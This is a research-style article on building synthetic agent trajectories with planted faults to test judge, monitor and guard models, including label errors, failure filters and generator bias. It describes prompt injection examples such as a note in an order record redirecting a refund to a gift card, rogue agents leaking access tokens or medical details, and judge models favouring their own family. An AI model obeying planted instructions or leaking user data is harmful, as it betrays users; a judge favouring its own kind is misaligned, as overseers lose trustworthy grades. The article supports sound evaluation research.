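# Agent test data written by language models: cross-model pairing, stratified model sampling and the biases that remain

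## Agent trajectories and why language models are used to write them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools. It reads a request, picks an action, calls a tool such as an order database or a payment system, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task complete. A trajectory records one such run in order, starting with the task and followed by each thought the model wrote down, each tool call and each tool result. In a live system, logging code wrapped around the agent produces this record. In their survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that such logs may also include timings, token counts and permissions, and that they show steps the final output usually leaves out.

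These records have to be read, increasingly by another language model. It may act as a judge that grades how well the agent handled a case, a monitor that looks for misconduct, or a guard model that labels a run safe or unsafe. These models make mistakes, so they need to be tested on trajectories whose faults are already known. Language models now write many of those test trajectories.

### A refund with one step missing

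In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent first identifies the customer, then finds the order and the product's refund rules. It must check that the order is eligible before it pays anything, pay only the amount the rules allow, and then reply to the customer. The invented run below follows the same pattern. A customer writes that the kettle from order 5512 leaks and asks for a refund.

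| Step | Thought | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to confirm who is asking. | get_customer | Identity verified |
| 2 | Now the order. | lookup_order (5512) | Kettle, $48.00, delivered 12 days ago |
| 3 | What are the rules for this item? | get_policy (kettle) | Full refund within 30 days, if the order is eligible |
| 4 | It is inside the 30 days, so I can refund it. | issue_refund (5512, $48.00) | Refund issued |
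| 5 | The customer should know. | reply | Message sent: $48.00 is on its way |

The fault is at step 4, where the agent pays without first calling the tool check_eligibility. In the clean version of this run, the agent makes that call between steps 3 and 4. An order can fall inside the return window and still not qualify, for instance because the shop has already refunded it. This order did qualify, so the customer gets the right sum, and the final message is word for word the same in both runs.

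In notation close to Mohammadi's, a trajectory is $\tau = (g, s_1, \ldots, s_T, a)$, where $g$ is the request, $a$ is the final reply, and each step $s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t)$ consists of a thought, a tool call and an observation (what the tool returned). Its label records whether the trajectory is faulty, at which step, with what type of fault, and whether the outcome was left intact. The kettle trajectory is labelled faulty at step 4, with a skipped check as the fault type and the outcome intact.

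Faults that leave an agent's reply unchanged show why the label has to be exact. Mohammadi tested a judge model with 14 billion parameters on four types of these faults, giving it only the request and the reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, but it could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical for the clean runs they were made from. It flagged those clean runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and was instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

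Five steps is very short for an agent trajectory. *AgentDoG2* (2026) introduces ATBench-Pro, a safety benchmark of 1,000 trajectories that average 49 tool calls and about 57,500 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short novel.

### Testing the agent and testing the reader

Builders of synthetic data may be after either of two things, and the word "benchmark" covers both.

They may want tasks for scoring a live agent, which attempts each one in a simulated environment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) describes 507 such tasks in retail, hotels, insurance and other businesses. Programs inspect the company's records after the agent has finished. The kettle run would probably pass that kind of check, because the money ended up where it should.

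Test builders may instead want finished trajectories. A judge, monitor or guard model then reads a stored record and gives a verdict, and the test scores that model. No agent runs during the test. ATBench-Pro works this way, as does *PADMÉ* (2026), which synthesises data for comparing models that grade agents. In its comparison, more lenient graders tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.725 between the average score a grader gave and its performance. The difficulties discussed below mainly affect finished trajectories, because the model-written text, including the phrasing of each thought, is itself the test material.

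A stored trajectory can also serve as a reference answer for an agent. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of synthetic data for that purpose, but its account of why developers turn to synthetic data applies to both uses.

### Why real trajectories are scarce

Companies that run agents have plenty of logs, but the logs contain customers' emails, travel details and business secrets. Wang, Maddi and colleagues cite this as one reason production data often cannot be used for testing. The other is that there is too little of it, especially before a product launches. *Synthesis Through Simulation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes business and legal restrictions that also cover enterprise systems and even their database layouts, so outsiders cannot easily recreate the setting. Datasets with feedback from actual users exist but are small. The one in *SIRCA* (2026), drawn from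 telecommunications network operations, has 50 samples.

A subtler obstacle is that ordinary logs contain too few examples of any one fault, even though failure in general is common. On Guy's business tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed about a third of its first attempts. But if a support agent adds an unauthorised promise to one reply in 500, collecting a hundred examples takes 50,000 runs. A person or a model then has to read the replies to find them, because a program will not easily pick them out. Mohammadi's rule checker, for example, catches every skipped eligibility check but none of the invented promises, because it does not check the text of the reply.

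The Who&When dataset gives figures for how much work it takes to label failed runs. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The runs were attempts at questions from two public benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench, so even these logs don't record agents working for customers. For each log, three experts had to name the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

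The definition they worked with is a counterfactual one. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run fails and $0$ if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would result if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$ and the later steps had adjusted accordingly. The mistake $(i,t)$ is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

Where several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

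To apply this by hand, an annotator follows every agent's reasoning and, where an agent used a web browser, visits the pages to check whether the information was there. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, 84.3 in all, or a little under half an hour per log. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. For Magentic-One, a system with especially long logs, they sampled only 30 of the GAIA questions and left out the rest as too complex to annotate.

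Other hand-labelled collections are about the same size. *CatchBench* (2026) lists one with 200 expert-annotated failures and another, for agents that operate a desktop computer, with 204. *RecordRoute* (2026) uses another set of 218 natural failures. Long runs are hard to label. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a trajectory may have hundreds of steps, and that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous because finding it can take considerable domain expertise.

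An alternative is to have a model do the labelling. Stoica (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, reports a project that developed a list of 14 failure types from 150 traces with expert annotators, then had a language model apply the list to more than 1,600 traces, in high agreement with human labels. Naming a type of failure is probably easier than finding the step where it began, though. On Who&When, the best automated method of 2025 found the right step in 14.2% of cases. Models have improved a great deal since, but their accuracy is only part of the objection. If a model supplies the answer key, a judge's score measures the judge's agreement with that model.

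The alternative is to insert the fault deliberately, so that its position and type are known from the start. Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs, 67 times as many as the original. Its builders, according to *ReCast* (2026), inserted a controlled error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. Labelling that many runs by hand at the three experts' rate would take about 5,600 hours, close to three years of full-time work for one person.

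Neither version of Who&When would include the kettle run. The refund went through correctly, so the run has no decisive error, and a filter that keeps only runs whose outcome changed would discard it. Labels by construction can cover such faults, but only if the builder thinks of them and doesn't filter them out.

None of this strictly requires a language model. Mohammadi's runs come from a fixed six-step script, and a program inserts the faults, so the labels are exact and need no annotation, but the runs are uniform. When Mohammadi put a real agent in the same support-desk setting, none of its 60 replies matched the script's. Each new domain also needs a new script, whereas a language model can produce runs about hospitals, banks and code repositories from a page of instructions, with wording that varies at least somewhat between runs.

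### Generator, injector, validator, evaluator

Producing and using such a dataset involves four roles. The *generator* is the language model that writes the trajectory or acts as the agent whose run becomes the trajectory. The *injector* is the language model that inserts the fault. The *validator*, which may be a rule, a model or a person, accepts or rejects the finished trajectory before release. The *evaluator under test* is the judge, monitor, guard model or failure-locating method that reads the released trajectories and receives a score.

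In the kettle example, the generator would write the clean run with all six calls. The injector would delete the eligibility check and perhaps reword the thought at step 4 so that the jump from policy to payment reads naturally. A validator would confirm that the check is gone and that the other results are still consistent with each other. The evaluator under test would then get the five-step run without being told that anything is missing.

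Projects fill these roles in very different ways. In Mohammadi's testbed, programs do everything up to the release, and language models appear only as the judges being tested. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, has no injector. Its agents make their own mistakes while attempting tasks, and its builders chose agent models of different families, sizes and reasoning settings so that the failures would not all come from one kind of model. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had a single open model write all 12,536 trajectories, including the faults. A program then checked the structure of each run, a language model screened the data, and people audited 1,200 trajectories by hand. The screening model misjudged harmless runs that resembled attacks, so its approval was weak evidence that the labels were right.

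One model can therefore be both generator and injector, and a builder could also use it as the validator and as an evaluator under test. In that extreme case, the model is scored on recognising mistakes that it devised and approved itself, in a run it also wrote.

### Fault injection and prompt injection

The word "injection" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and many datasets involve both. In *fault injection*, a dataset builder deliberately inserts an error or misbehaviour into a record, so that the location and type of the fault are known. Software engineers have long tested their tools this way, by planting bugs in working programs. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. This works because language models do not reliably separate the data they process from the instructions they follow.

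Deleting the eligibility check from the kettle run is fault injection, with no attacker involved. If the order record at step 2 instead contained a note that refunds for this order must go to a certain gift card, that note would be a prompt injection. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the refund to the gift card. If the agent ignores the note and refunds the customer, the trajectory contains an attack but no misbehaviour.

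When a builder writes a trajectory in which an agent obeys a planted instruction, the misbehaviour is the injected fault and the prompt injection is its cause within the story. Such runs are the largest group in AgentDrift, but less than half of the total. The attack succeeds in 5,536 runs, the agent resists it in 1,500, another 1,500 contain legitimate content that only looks like an attack, and 4,000 are ordinary. The step labels distinguish the point where the hidden instruction enters from the steps that serve the attacker. Several earlier datasets label a resisted attack simply as safe, which hides whether a guard model reacts to the agent's conduct or just to the presence of suspicious text.

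### How a maker's habits reach the score

A model that writes thousands of trajectories tends to reuse phrases, write thoughts of a similar length and make agents fail in the same ways. These patterns can bias a test in favour of evaluators that are the same model as the generator or injector, or a close relative. The extra score is called the *generator advantage*. It is possible but not certain, so it has to be checked for. When *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, used a different model to rewrite the data for 15 users, no model's accuracy changed by more than 4.7 points and the ranking stayed the same.

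A model's writing habits can also reveal which runs contain faults. If the injector writes "I can proceed directly" every time it removes a check, and clean runs never contain those words, an evaluator tuned on similar data can find every fault by looking for the phrase, without understanding what a refund requires. Such a feature is a *label cue*. Generator advantage mainly distorts the comparison between evaluators, because it helps only some of them. A label cue can raise the scores of evaluators from every family, in which case the ranking may look reasonable even though all the scores are too high.

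## Four ways to make a trajectory with a known fault

The more of a trajectory a model writes, the more its habits can shape the test. Builders use four main methods. A model can write a whole run from a prompt, change one step of a recorded run, change one step and rewrite everything after it, or disturb an agent while it works and let the run finish. All four methods could give the kettle refund the same label (faulty at step 4, skipped check), but the evidence for that label differs a good deal between them.

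### Writing the whole run from one prompt

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measure how soon a monitor notices that a coding agent has gone rogue, meaning that it has left its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. For that they needed runs with a known moment of departure. They catalogued 127 incident patterns, some from agents that team members had watched at work and others from public security databases, and had GPT-4o and Claude-3 turn them into 9,429 trajectories. (Their list of limitations mentions only GPT-4o.)

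The prompt has a fixed set of fields. Their data covers only coding agents, but for the kettle refund the fields might look like this:

| Field | Clean run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Handle the refund request for order 5512 | The same |
| Mode | Clean | Rogue |
| Violation | None | Pays a refund without checking eligibility |
| Diverge at step | None | 4 |
| Number of steps | 6 | 5 |

For each step, the model writes the type of action, the action itself and a brief reason. No tools run, so the model also invents anything that get_policy or lookup_order appears to return.

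The length $n$ is drawn uniformly from 3 to 20, and the step of divergence from 2 to $n-1$. A five-step run therefore goes wrong at step 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and never at step 1 or 5. On the support desk, this would exclude an agent that fails to identify the customer at the first step and one that makes an unauthorised promise in its last message.

For each faulty run, the model first writes a clean run of the same task. Felicia and colleagues describe the violation as the only difference within a pair, but they note in an appendix that the steps before the divergence are not identical, because the model writes each run from scratch with the mode already in its prompt. When the model writes step 1 of the faulty kettle run, it already has the instruction to skip a check at step 4. It might, for instance, leave the eligibility rule out of the policy result to make the omission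 look natural.

The label records the fault the model was told to produce, and the model may not have complied. It might skip the check a step early, or write an order record that already marks the order as eligible, which would make the payment legitimate. Felicia and colleagues therefore used a program to confirm that the labelled step was present, and a separate model instance to classify each run and locate the divergence. According to the appendix, four of the authors then reviewed every run on which this instance disagreed with the label, plus a 20% sample of the others, but according to the main text they reviewed all the runs. Their agreement on the step of divergence had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For any runs they did not review, the label rests on the prompt and the separate instance's agreement with the label.

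The method is cheap. Model calls for the whole project, including the tests of monitors, cost about $340, or less than four cents per trajectory.

### Editing one step of a recorded run

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) test guard models on more than 1,000 tool-calling runs in 12 risk categories, from privacy leaks to hallucinations. They make the faulty runs by altering harmless ones. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which reuses the data, gives examples. In one, the agent wrongly decides that a tool needs login details and gives it the user's access token. In another, it puts the user's diagnosis and prescription into a public post.

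In the kettle example, the injector would take the clean six-step run, delete the call to check_eligibility and leave everything else unchanged. The original and edited runs form a nearly perfect matched pair, and the remaining tool results are the recorded ones.

The later steps were written for the clean run, so they may not fit the edited one. In the clean run, the thought before the payment might read "The order is eligible, so I can refund it". After the deletion, that thought refers to a check that never took place, and a judge could catch the contradiction without knowing the refund procedure. The injector can rewrite the thought, but that adds more model-written text. Other faults require more repairs. If the edit raises the refund to $84, the recorded result and the closing message still mention $48.

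Comparing the two files shows exactly where the fault is. Its consequences are unknown because nobody reruns the trajectory after altering it. *Agent Safety From Within* says that the label represents the hazard the builders specified, not a failure that anyone observed. There is also no evidence that an agent would have made this mistake.

Such tight pairs do make it possible to check whether a detector reacts to any damaged tool description, even when the damage does not matter. *Agent Safety From Within* does this with placebo runs, which move the same edit to a tool the agent never uses. Its detector, which reads the internal activations of a small model, separated unsafe from harmless runs with a rank accuracy of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. It separated placebo from harmless runs with a rank accuracy of only 0.544. The detector was therefore responding to more than the presence of an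 edit, at least for the two fault types in that experiment.

### Changing a step and regenerating what follows

Regeneration removes the contradictions by replacing the later steps. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to build TrajBench, a dataset for training and testing models that find the first faulty step in a run so that an agent can retry from that point. They began with 37,625 expert runs from an existing collection. A validator model rejected about 3,200 of them for flawed reasoning.

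In the kettle run, steps 1 to 3 would stay as they are. The injector then writes a faulty step 4, perhaps with the thought "The order lookup has already confirmed that this qualifies", followed by the payment. A language model writes the rest, instructed to stay consistent with the error. The closing message might assure the customer that the shop has checked the order. The dataset's software labels step 4 as faulty because the injector intervened there.

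The text is now coherent, but the model invents everything after the fault, including the tool results. The instruction to stay consistent also means that the agent doesn't notice its mistake, which a real agent sometimes would.

TrajBench pairs each of its 31,742 faulty runs with its source run, for a total of 63,484 runs. About a third of the faulty runs are task failures. Another third are inefficient, with the agent looping or taking a detour that doesn't change the outcome. In the rest, the agent continues even though the task is impossible or already finished.

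People reviewed 500 runs and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled faulty step in 94.5%. These rates are good, but if the second holds for all the faulty runs, about 1,750 of them are labelled with the wrong step. The reviewers also seem to have checked labels they could see, which is easier than finding the step unaided. The experts who labelled Who&When from scratch were often unsure of their answers.

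Some disagreement may come from the labelling rule. To make an agent continue after the task is finished, Liu, Zhang and colleagues insert a "task completed" message into the tool result at step $t$ and tell the agent to ignore it. They label the fault at step $t$, but the agent does nothing wrong until step $t+1$.

### Disturbing a live agent

The most laborious method needs a working environment. The builder starts from a run that succeeded, inserts a fault partway through, lets the agent continue with real tools, and keeps the result only if the run now fails.

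Suppose the support desk replays steps 1 to 3 of the clean kettle run exactly. At step 4, the injector adds a line to the agent's prompt telling it to refund the customer without an eligibility check. The agent writes a thought and calls issue_refund. The injector then removes the line, and the agent continues on its own. When the run ends, a program checks the shop's records, finds that the right customer received $48, and counts the run as a success, and the builder discards the run.

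The builder keeps a trajectory with a skipped check only if the skip makes the records wrong. Suppose the shop has already refunded the kettle. In the clean run, the agent calls check_eligibility, finds the earlier refund and declines the request. In the disturbed run, the agent skips the check and issues a second refund. The records are now wrong, so the builder keeps the trajectory with step 4 as its label.

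*Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to six multi-agent systems. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed, which makes output as repeatable as possible. A separate injector model, with a higher temperature for variety, received a plan listing the agents to corrupt and the kinds of error to produce. It then altered what an agent read or replaced what the agent wrote. The paper calls altering the input "prompt injection", but there is no attacker, so it is fault injection in the sense used here. *Aegis* kept the 9,533 runs that failed and used the plan as the label, which identifies the agents and types of error but not the step where the error occurred.

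*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels the step that causes a failure, using two procedures. The first picks several steps of a successful run at random, corrupts the action at one of them and simulates the rest again. It tries the chosen steps in turn until one corruption makes the run fail. The second procedure labels natural failures. An analyser model is given the correct answer and proposes a better action for the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the analyser moves on to the next step. The first step whose correction rescues the run gets the label. Together, the two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

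In *Who&When Pro* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues inject a failure only after exactly replaying the successful steps that precede it. The text before the fault therefore contains no hint that a fault is coming, unlike the opening of a run written with "rogue" in the prompt. The runs come from 26 benchmarks. According to Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the injection is an instruction added to the agent's prompt at one step. In runs of a text game, for example, one agent substitutes a CD for a cellphone, and another declares a book ready to be placed before finding it.

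### When a label by construction is wrong

*CatchBench* treats the injection point as a label that is "correct by construction" in its testing standard, because the builder fixes it before any detector processes the run. The label correctly records where the builder intervened, but a judge has to find where the agent went wrong or which mistake made the run fail, and either can differ from the injection point.

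A planned fault may never happen. An agent can ignore an instruction to misbehave, and a fault placed in a tool has no effect if the agent doesn't call that tool. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a safeguard that places small programs between the agent and its tools. When a fault occurs, these programs record its type and location in a separate file. If the builder wanted check_eligibility to time out but the agent never called it, the file would contain no record of that timeout.

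*Aegis* takes its labels from the plan, and its filter checks only that the run failed. If the plan names two agents and only one misbehaves, both are still labelled faulty. Kong and colleagues later corrected the labels for at least one system whose agents interact in changing patterns, but some mismatches remain. In 600 *Aegis* conversations, Xu and Gao found 417 labelled names that matched no agent listed for the conversation. Differences in capitalization or stray spaces explained 275 of these, leaving 142 mismatches.

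A fault can also be harmless. If the injector makes the agent misremember the delivery as 13 days ago instead of 12, the kettle is still well inside the 30-day limit. A judge that lets this pass has arguably made the right decision, but it counts as an error under the answer key. Only the live method tests whether a fault is harmless, and that test checks only the final outcome.

The agent may also recover by calling check_eligibility after it pays and finding that the order qualifies. Whether step 4 is still a fault then depends on the purpose of the test. It breaks the procedure, so a compliance monitor should report it, but it caused no failure. Recovered runs are probably rare in these datasets, because the model is told not to recover during regeneration and the live method discards runs that end well.

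A second error is harder to deal with. After the skipped check, the agent might promise the customer a free replacement, and the run might fail for that reason alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues state that if an injected run fails, the injected step is the decisive error "by definition", reasoning that removing the fault restores the original run, which succeeded. But the steps after the fault are newly generated, and regenerating them without the fault could also have led to failure.

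A small calculation gives the size of the problem. Let $h$ be the probability that the fault breaks the run, and let $b$ be the probability that a rerun from the same point fails for some other reason. If the two are independent, the share of kept runs in which the fault was harmless is

$$\frac{(1-h)\,b}{h+(1-h)\,b}.$$

With $h = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, this is 19%. For a mild fault with $h = 0.02$, it is 83%, so most of the labels for that type would blame the wrong step. The fixed seeds and zero temperature in *Aegis* reduce $b$. Rerunning each successful run several times without a fault would measure $b$.

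Chance also affects *AgenTracer*'s search through natural failures, because a rerun may succeed by luck before the analyser reaches the real mistake. If one rerun in ten succeeds by luck and eight harmless steps come before the mistake, the search reaches the right step only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). Lucky reruns always place the label too early in the trajectory.

Even a fault that did cause the failure may not have a single correct location. Deleting the eligibility check leaves a gap between steps 3 and 4, and calling step 4 faulty is a convention. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test where a language model diagnosed coding runs with known faults. When the injector had made an agent stop too soon, the model named the message right after the injection point in all 169 cases, so it scored zero under exact matching and 100% with a tolerance of one step.

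Users of these datasets have had to allow for such problems. According to *DeFA* (2026), some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which used the *AgenTracer* data among others for training, kept only runs that had a single error and a responsible agent that matched the labelled step.

The label "clean" is even weaker, because a builder usually infers it from the absence of a deliberate fault. The live method uses any successful run as its reference, so the five-step kettle run, which succeeds, could enter such a dataset as an example of correct behaviour.

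### What a failure filter keeps

Discarding every run that still succeeds makes the remaining labels more credible, but it also changes which faults the dataset contains. Figures in *VERSE* show by how much. The paper is mainly about software that improves an agent's prompts and tools, and Wang, Ge and colleagues wanted to know how often a single step decides the outcome. They took 297 runs in which a coding agent had resolved a real software issue and replayed each one unmodified to confirm that it still succeeded. Then they inserted faults of 15 kinds, one at a time.

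Of 3,868 valid fault insertions, 35.7% turned a successful trajectory into a failed one. Duplicating a retry loop did so 99.2% of the time, and truncating the context (the text the model has to work from) 0.4% of the time. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failure 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 6.7% for context faults as a group.

So many faults did no harm partly because long runs contain a lot of slack. The median successful run had 127 messages, and Wang, Ge and colleagues could cut it to four, let the agent continue from there, and still get a solved task.

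If fault type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the insertions and causes failure at rate $f_k$, its share after filtering is

$$\pi'_k = \frac{\pi_k f_k}{\sum_j \pi_j f_j}.$$

A builder who inserts equal numbers of duplicated retries and truncated contexts would end up with about 248 duplicated retries for every truncated context. Six of the 15 fault types account for more than three-quarters of the 1,354 failed runs that Wang, Ge and colleagues used to test diagnosis. The mix of faults affects a judge's average score because some faults are much easier to locate than others. In the same test, the diagnosing model found the exact step for 95.6% of corrupted tool arguments and for none of the duplicated retries.

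These rates may not carry over to other set-ups. In the replays that Wang, Ge and colleagues describe, the recorded actions run again in order, and the agent takes over only after the last one. If the faulty runs followed the same procedure, the agent had little chance to repair the damage, and a truncated context could hardly affect commands that were already recorded. An agent that chose every step after the fault itself might recover from more of the severe faults and fail on more of the mild ones.

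The filter also selects within each fault type. A skipped check stays in if it cost money and drops out if it happened to do no harm, even though the agent did the same thing. Since the starting runs must be successful, every failure comes from a task the agent could do. Each run also has one planned cause, while real failures often have no single cause. When Wang, Ge and colleagues tried to repair 298 natural failures, editing one step rescued 50.3% of them, and editing up to five rescued 67.1%.

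A filter can check for misconduct instead of task failure. In *MobileGrail* (2026), a safety dataset for agents that operate phones, the environment records the effect of every action, and a verifier judges whether that effect exceeds what the user authorised. *MobileGrail* keeps a run as unsafe only if it has such an effect, and the step that produced the effect becomes the label. Each unsafe run also has a harmless counterpart, in which the agent performs the same operation with permission or with acceptable content. On the support desk, the equivalent would be a program that looks for a refund with no eligibility check before it. That program would keep the original kettle run even though the customer was happy. This method only works for misconduct that somebody can define in advance, and if the verifier is a language model, its mistakes end up in the labels.

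The choice of method therefore depends on which weakness matters least for the test. Edited runs, where the fault's exact location is known, may be enough for comparing monitors on breaches of procedure. Testing whether judges can find the cause of a failure requires live runs, preferably with several reruns to show that the fault was responsible.

| Method | Realism | What the label establishes | Cost |
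|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run from one prompt | Low. A model invents the actions and the tool results. | What the prompt asked for. Further checks have to show that the model complied. | Very low: under four cents per run in the one project with a published figure |
| One step edited, the rest kept | High up to the edit. The later steps belong to a different history. | The exact place and content of the change, but no consequences | Low: a short edit and no execution |
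| One step changed, the rest regenerated | Moderate. The run reads smoothly, but everything after the fault is invented. | The place of the change, with 94.5% human agreement in TrajBench, but no observed outcome | Moderate: an edit and a long completion per run |
| Fault inserted in a live run, failures kept | Highest. Tools and later reactions are real, though the agent errs because the injector makes it. | The place of the intervention and a real failure. The causal link depends on how repeatable the run is. | High: a working environment and, at the rate in *VERSE*, about 2.8 attempts per kept run |

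## Do models score better on test data they made?

Researchers have tested whether models score better on exam questions, translations, chats and short stories that the models generated themselves, and most found that they do. There is much less evidence about agent runs.

### How to measure the advantage

A fair comparison between a model's score on its own data and its score on other data has to subtract the difference in difficulty, because some models write easier tests than others. In *PADMÉ*, one grader was 15.7 points less accurate on trajectories it had produced itself, mainly because those trajectories were harder for every grader.

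Let $s(m,g)$ be the accuracy of evaluator $m$ on trajectories by generator $g$, and let $o$ stand for the other generator. Let $\bar{s}_R(g)$ be the average accuracy on $g$'s data of some reference evaluators that wrote neither dataset. The generator advantage of $m$ is then

$$A(m) = \big[s(m,m) - s(m,o)\big] - \big[\bar{s}_R(m) - \bar{s}_R(o)\big].$$

Suppose models A and B each write a set of refund runs with planted faults. A, B and five other models then judge all the runs. The scores here are invented.

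| Evaluator | Runs written by A | Runs written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 66% |
| Model B | 72% | 68% |
| Average of the five others | 70% | 62% |

Model A scores 14 points higher on its own runs, but the five other models also score 8 points higher on them, so its advantage is 6 points. Model B has an advantage of 4 points even though it scores 4 points lower on its own runs, because the others score 8 points lower on them.

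Without the five other models, we could calculate only the sum of the two advantages, which is $(80-66)-(72-68)=10$. If the reference models are close relatives of A, or were trained on its output (a problem known as preference leakage), they may share part of its advantage, which would make the estimate for A too low.

Many papers call this effect self-preference, but that term usually means that a judge gives its own answers, or those of its relatives, better marks than they deserve. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, measures this kind of bias on agent runs. Three judges from different companies decided whether an attack had compromised the agent in each of 2,996 trajectories. GPT-4o-mini reported a compromise 1.0 percentage points less often than the average of the other two judges when the agent was a GPT model, and 1.5 points more often for all other agents. It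 was about 2.4 points more lenient toward its own family (the figures are rounded). In *Caesar* (2026), which tests web research agents, Gemini and Claude judges also gave full-length answers from their own families higher scores than the other judges did.

On a benchmark with known faults, self-preference can raise or lower the generator advantage, depending on the mix of faulty and clean runs. If GPT-4o-mini is lenient towards runs by GPT models, it scores lower on the faulty runs and higher on the clean ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) warns of self-preference in its own results, because Sonnet 4.6 produced all the trajectories in two of its datasets and is also one of the judges.

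Training-data contamination is a separate problem, in which a model has seen the test questions during training and remembers some of the answers. A generator advantage can appear even on new questions that no model has trained on. Contamination can still distort measurements of that advantage if researchers use an old, public test as their baseline, as they did in the most detailed study of the subject.

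### Exam questions and their answer keys

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write exam questions with answers and then take each other's tests. As a baseline they used established tests written by humans. They corrected for difficulty with a ratio instead of a difference, dividing each model's score by the average score of the reference models:

$$B(m) = \frac{s(m,m)}{\bar{s}_R(m)} - \frac{s(m,\text{human})}{\bar{s}_R(\text{human})}.$$

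The average was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. A value of 0.103 means a model with average accuracy on the human test scores about 10% above average on its own test, for example 66% where the average is 60%.

Individual values are less reliable, because some models had probably seen the human tests. A statistical check for contamination flagged two of the seven models in maths and four in language understanding. The flagged models' scores on the human tests are too high, which makes their advantage look too small and, since all the scores are relative, makes the advantage of the uncontaminated models look too large.

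Yuan and colleagues then isolated three possible causes by letting the model contribute only one ingredient of the test at a time.

| Cause | What the model contributes | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | It rewords human questions. The human answer key stays. | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | It writes the questions. OpenAI's o3-mini stands in for the humans who would reword and answer them. | 0.025 | 0.008 |
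| Wrong labels | It answers human questions, and its answers become the key. | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the three parts in maths and 80% in language understanding. That sum is larger than the total advantage (0.137 against 0.103 in maths), so the parts must overlap, and the percentages are only a rough guide.

Wrong labels have this effect because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose that on some question model A gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, while B gives the same wrong answer 20% of the time and the right one 80% of the time. If A writes the key and later takes the test, its two answers agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. With B's key, A's expected score is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 38\%$. Its true accuracy is 30%. In general, if $p_A(y)$ and $p_B(y)$ are the probabilities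 that the two models give answer $y$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_y p_A(y)^2 + \sum_y p_B(y)^2\Big) \ \ge\ \sum_y p_A(y)\,p_B(y),$$

because the left side minus the right side is half the sum of $(p_A(y)-p_B(y))^2$. On average, then, models agree with their own keys at least as often as with each other's.

Labels by construction should remove much of this problem, but not all of it, since the label records whether a fault was planted and not the model's opinion of a finished run. Suppose a generator wrongly counts the 30-day refund window from the day a customer contacts the shop. It may write a supposedly clean run in which the agent refunds a kettle that is six months old. The dataset labels the run clean because no fault was planted in it. A judge that makes the same error passes the run and is scored as correct, while a better judge flags the refund and is scored as wrong.

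To offset the advantage models have on questions they wrote, Yuan and colleagues combine several generators. Each generator proposes topics and other attributes for the questions, and all of them then write questions from the merged lists. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question. The model that wrote the question also receives the other models' answers and reasoning, and can correct its answer key.

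The finished tests then go into a weighted pool. Every test starts with the same weight. A program calculates each model's weighted average score $\bar{x}$ across the tests, and gives test $i$ a new weight according to how well the scores on it, $x^i$, correlate with those averages:

$$\alpha_i \propto \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{corr}(x^i, \bar{x})\big) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. It repeats the calculation until the weights settle, and draws questions from each test in proportion. A test that ranks the models very differently from the rest contributes few questions. This works only as long as the generators have different biases.

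The advantage fell from 0.113 to 0.009, averaged over three subjects and two ways of prompting the generators. The correlation with scores on the human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens. Most of the improvement came from pooling. With the main prompting method in maths, the question-level steps reduced the advantage from 0.121 to 0.100, pooling with equal weights reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights reduced it to 0.014.

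Dilution explains much of that drop. In a pool of five generators, each model wrote a fifth of the questions, and a fifth of 0.100 is 0.020. With equal weights, the advantage was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven. Writing more questions did not reduce the advantage, which stayed at about 0.021 when Yuan and colleagues went from 50 questions per sub-task to 200.

### Translation without an answer key

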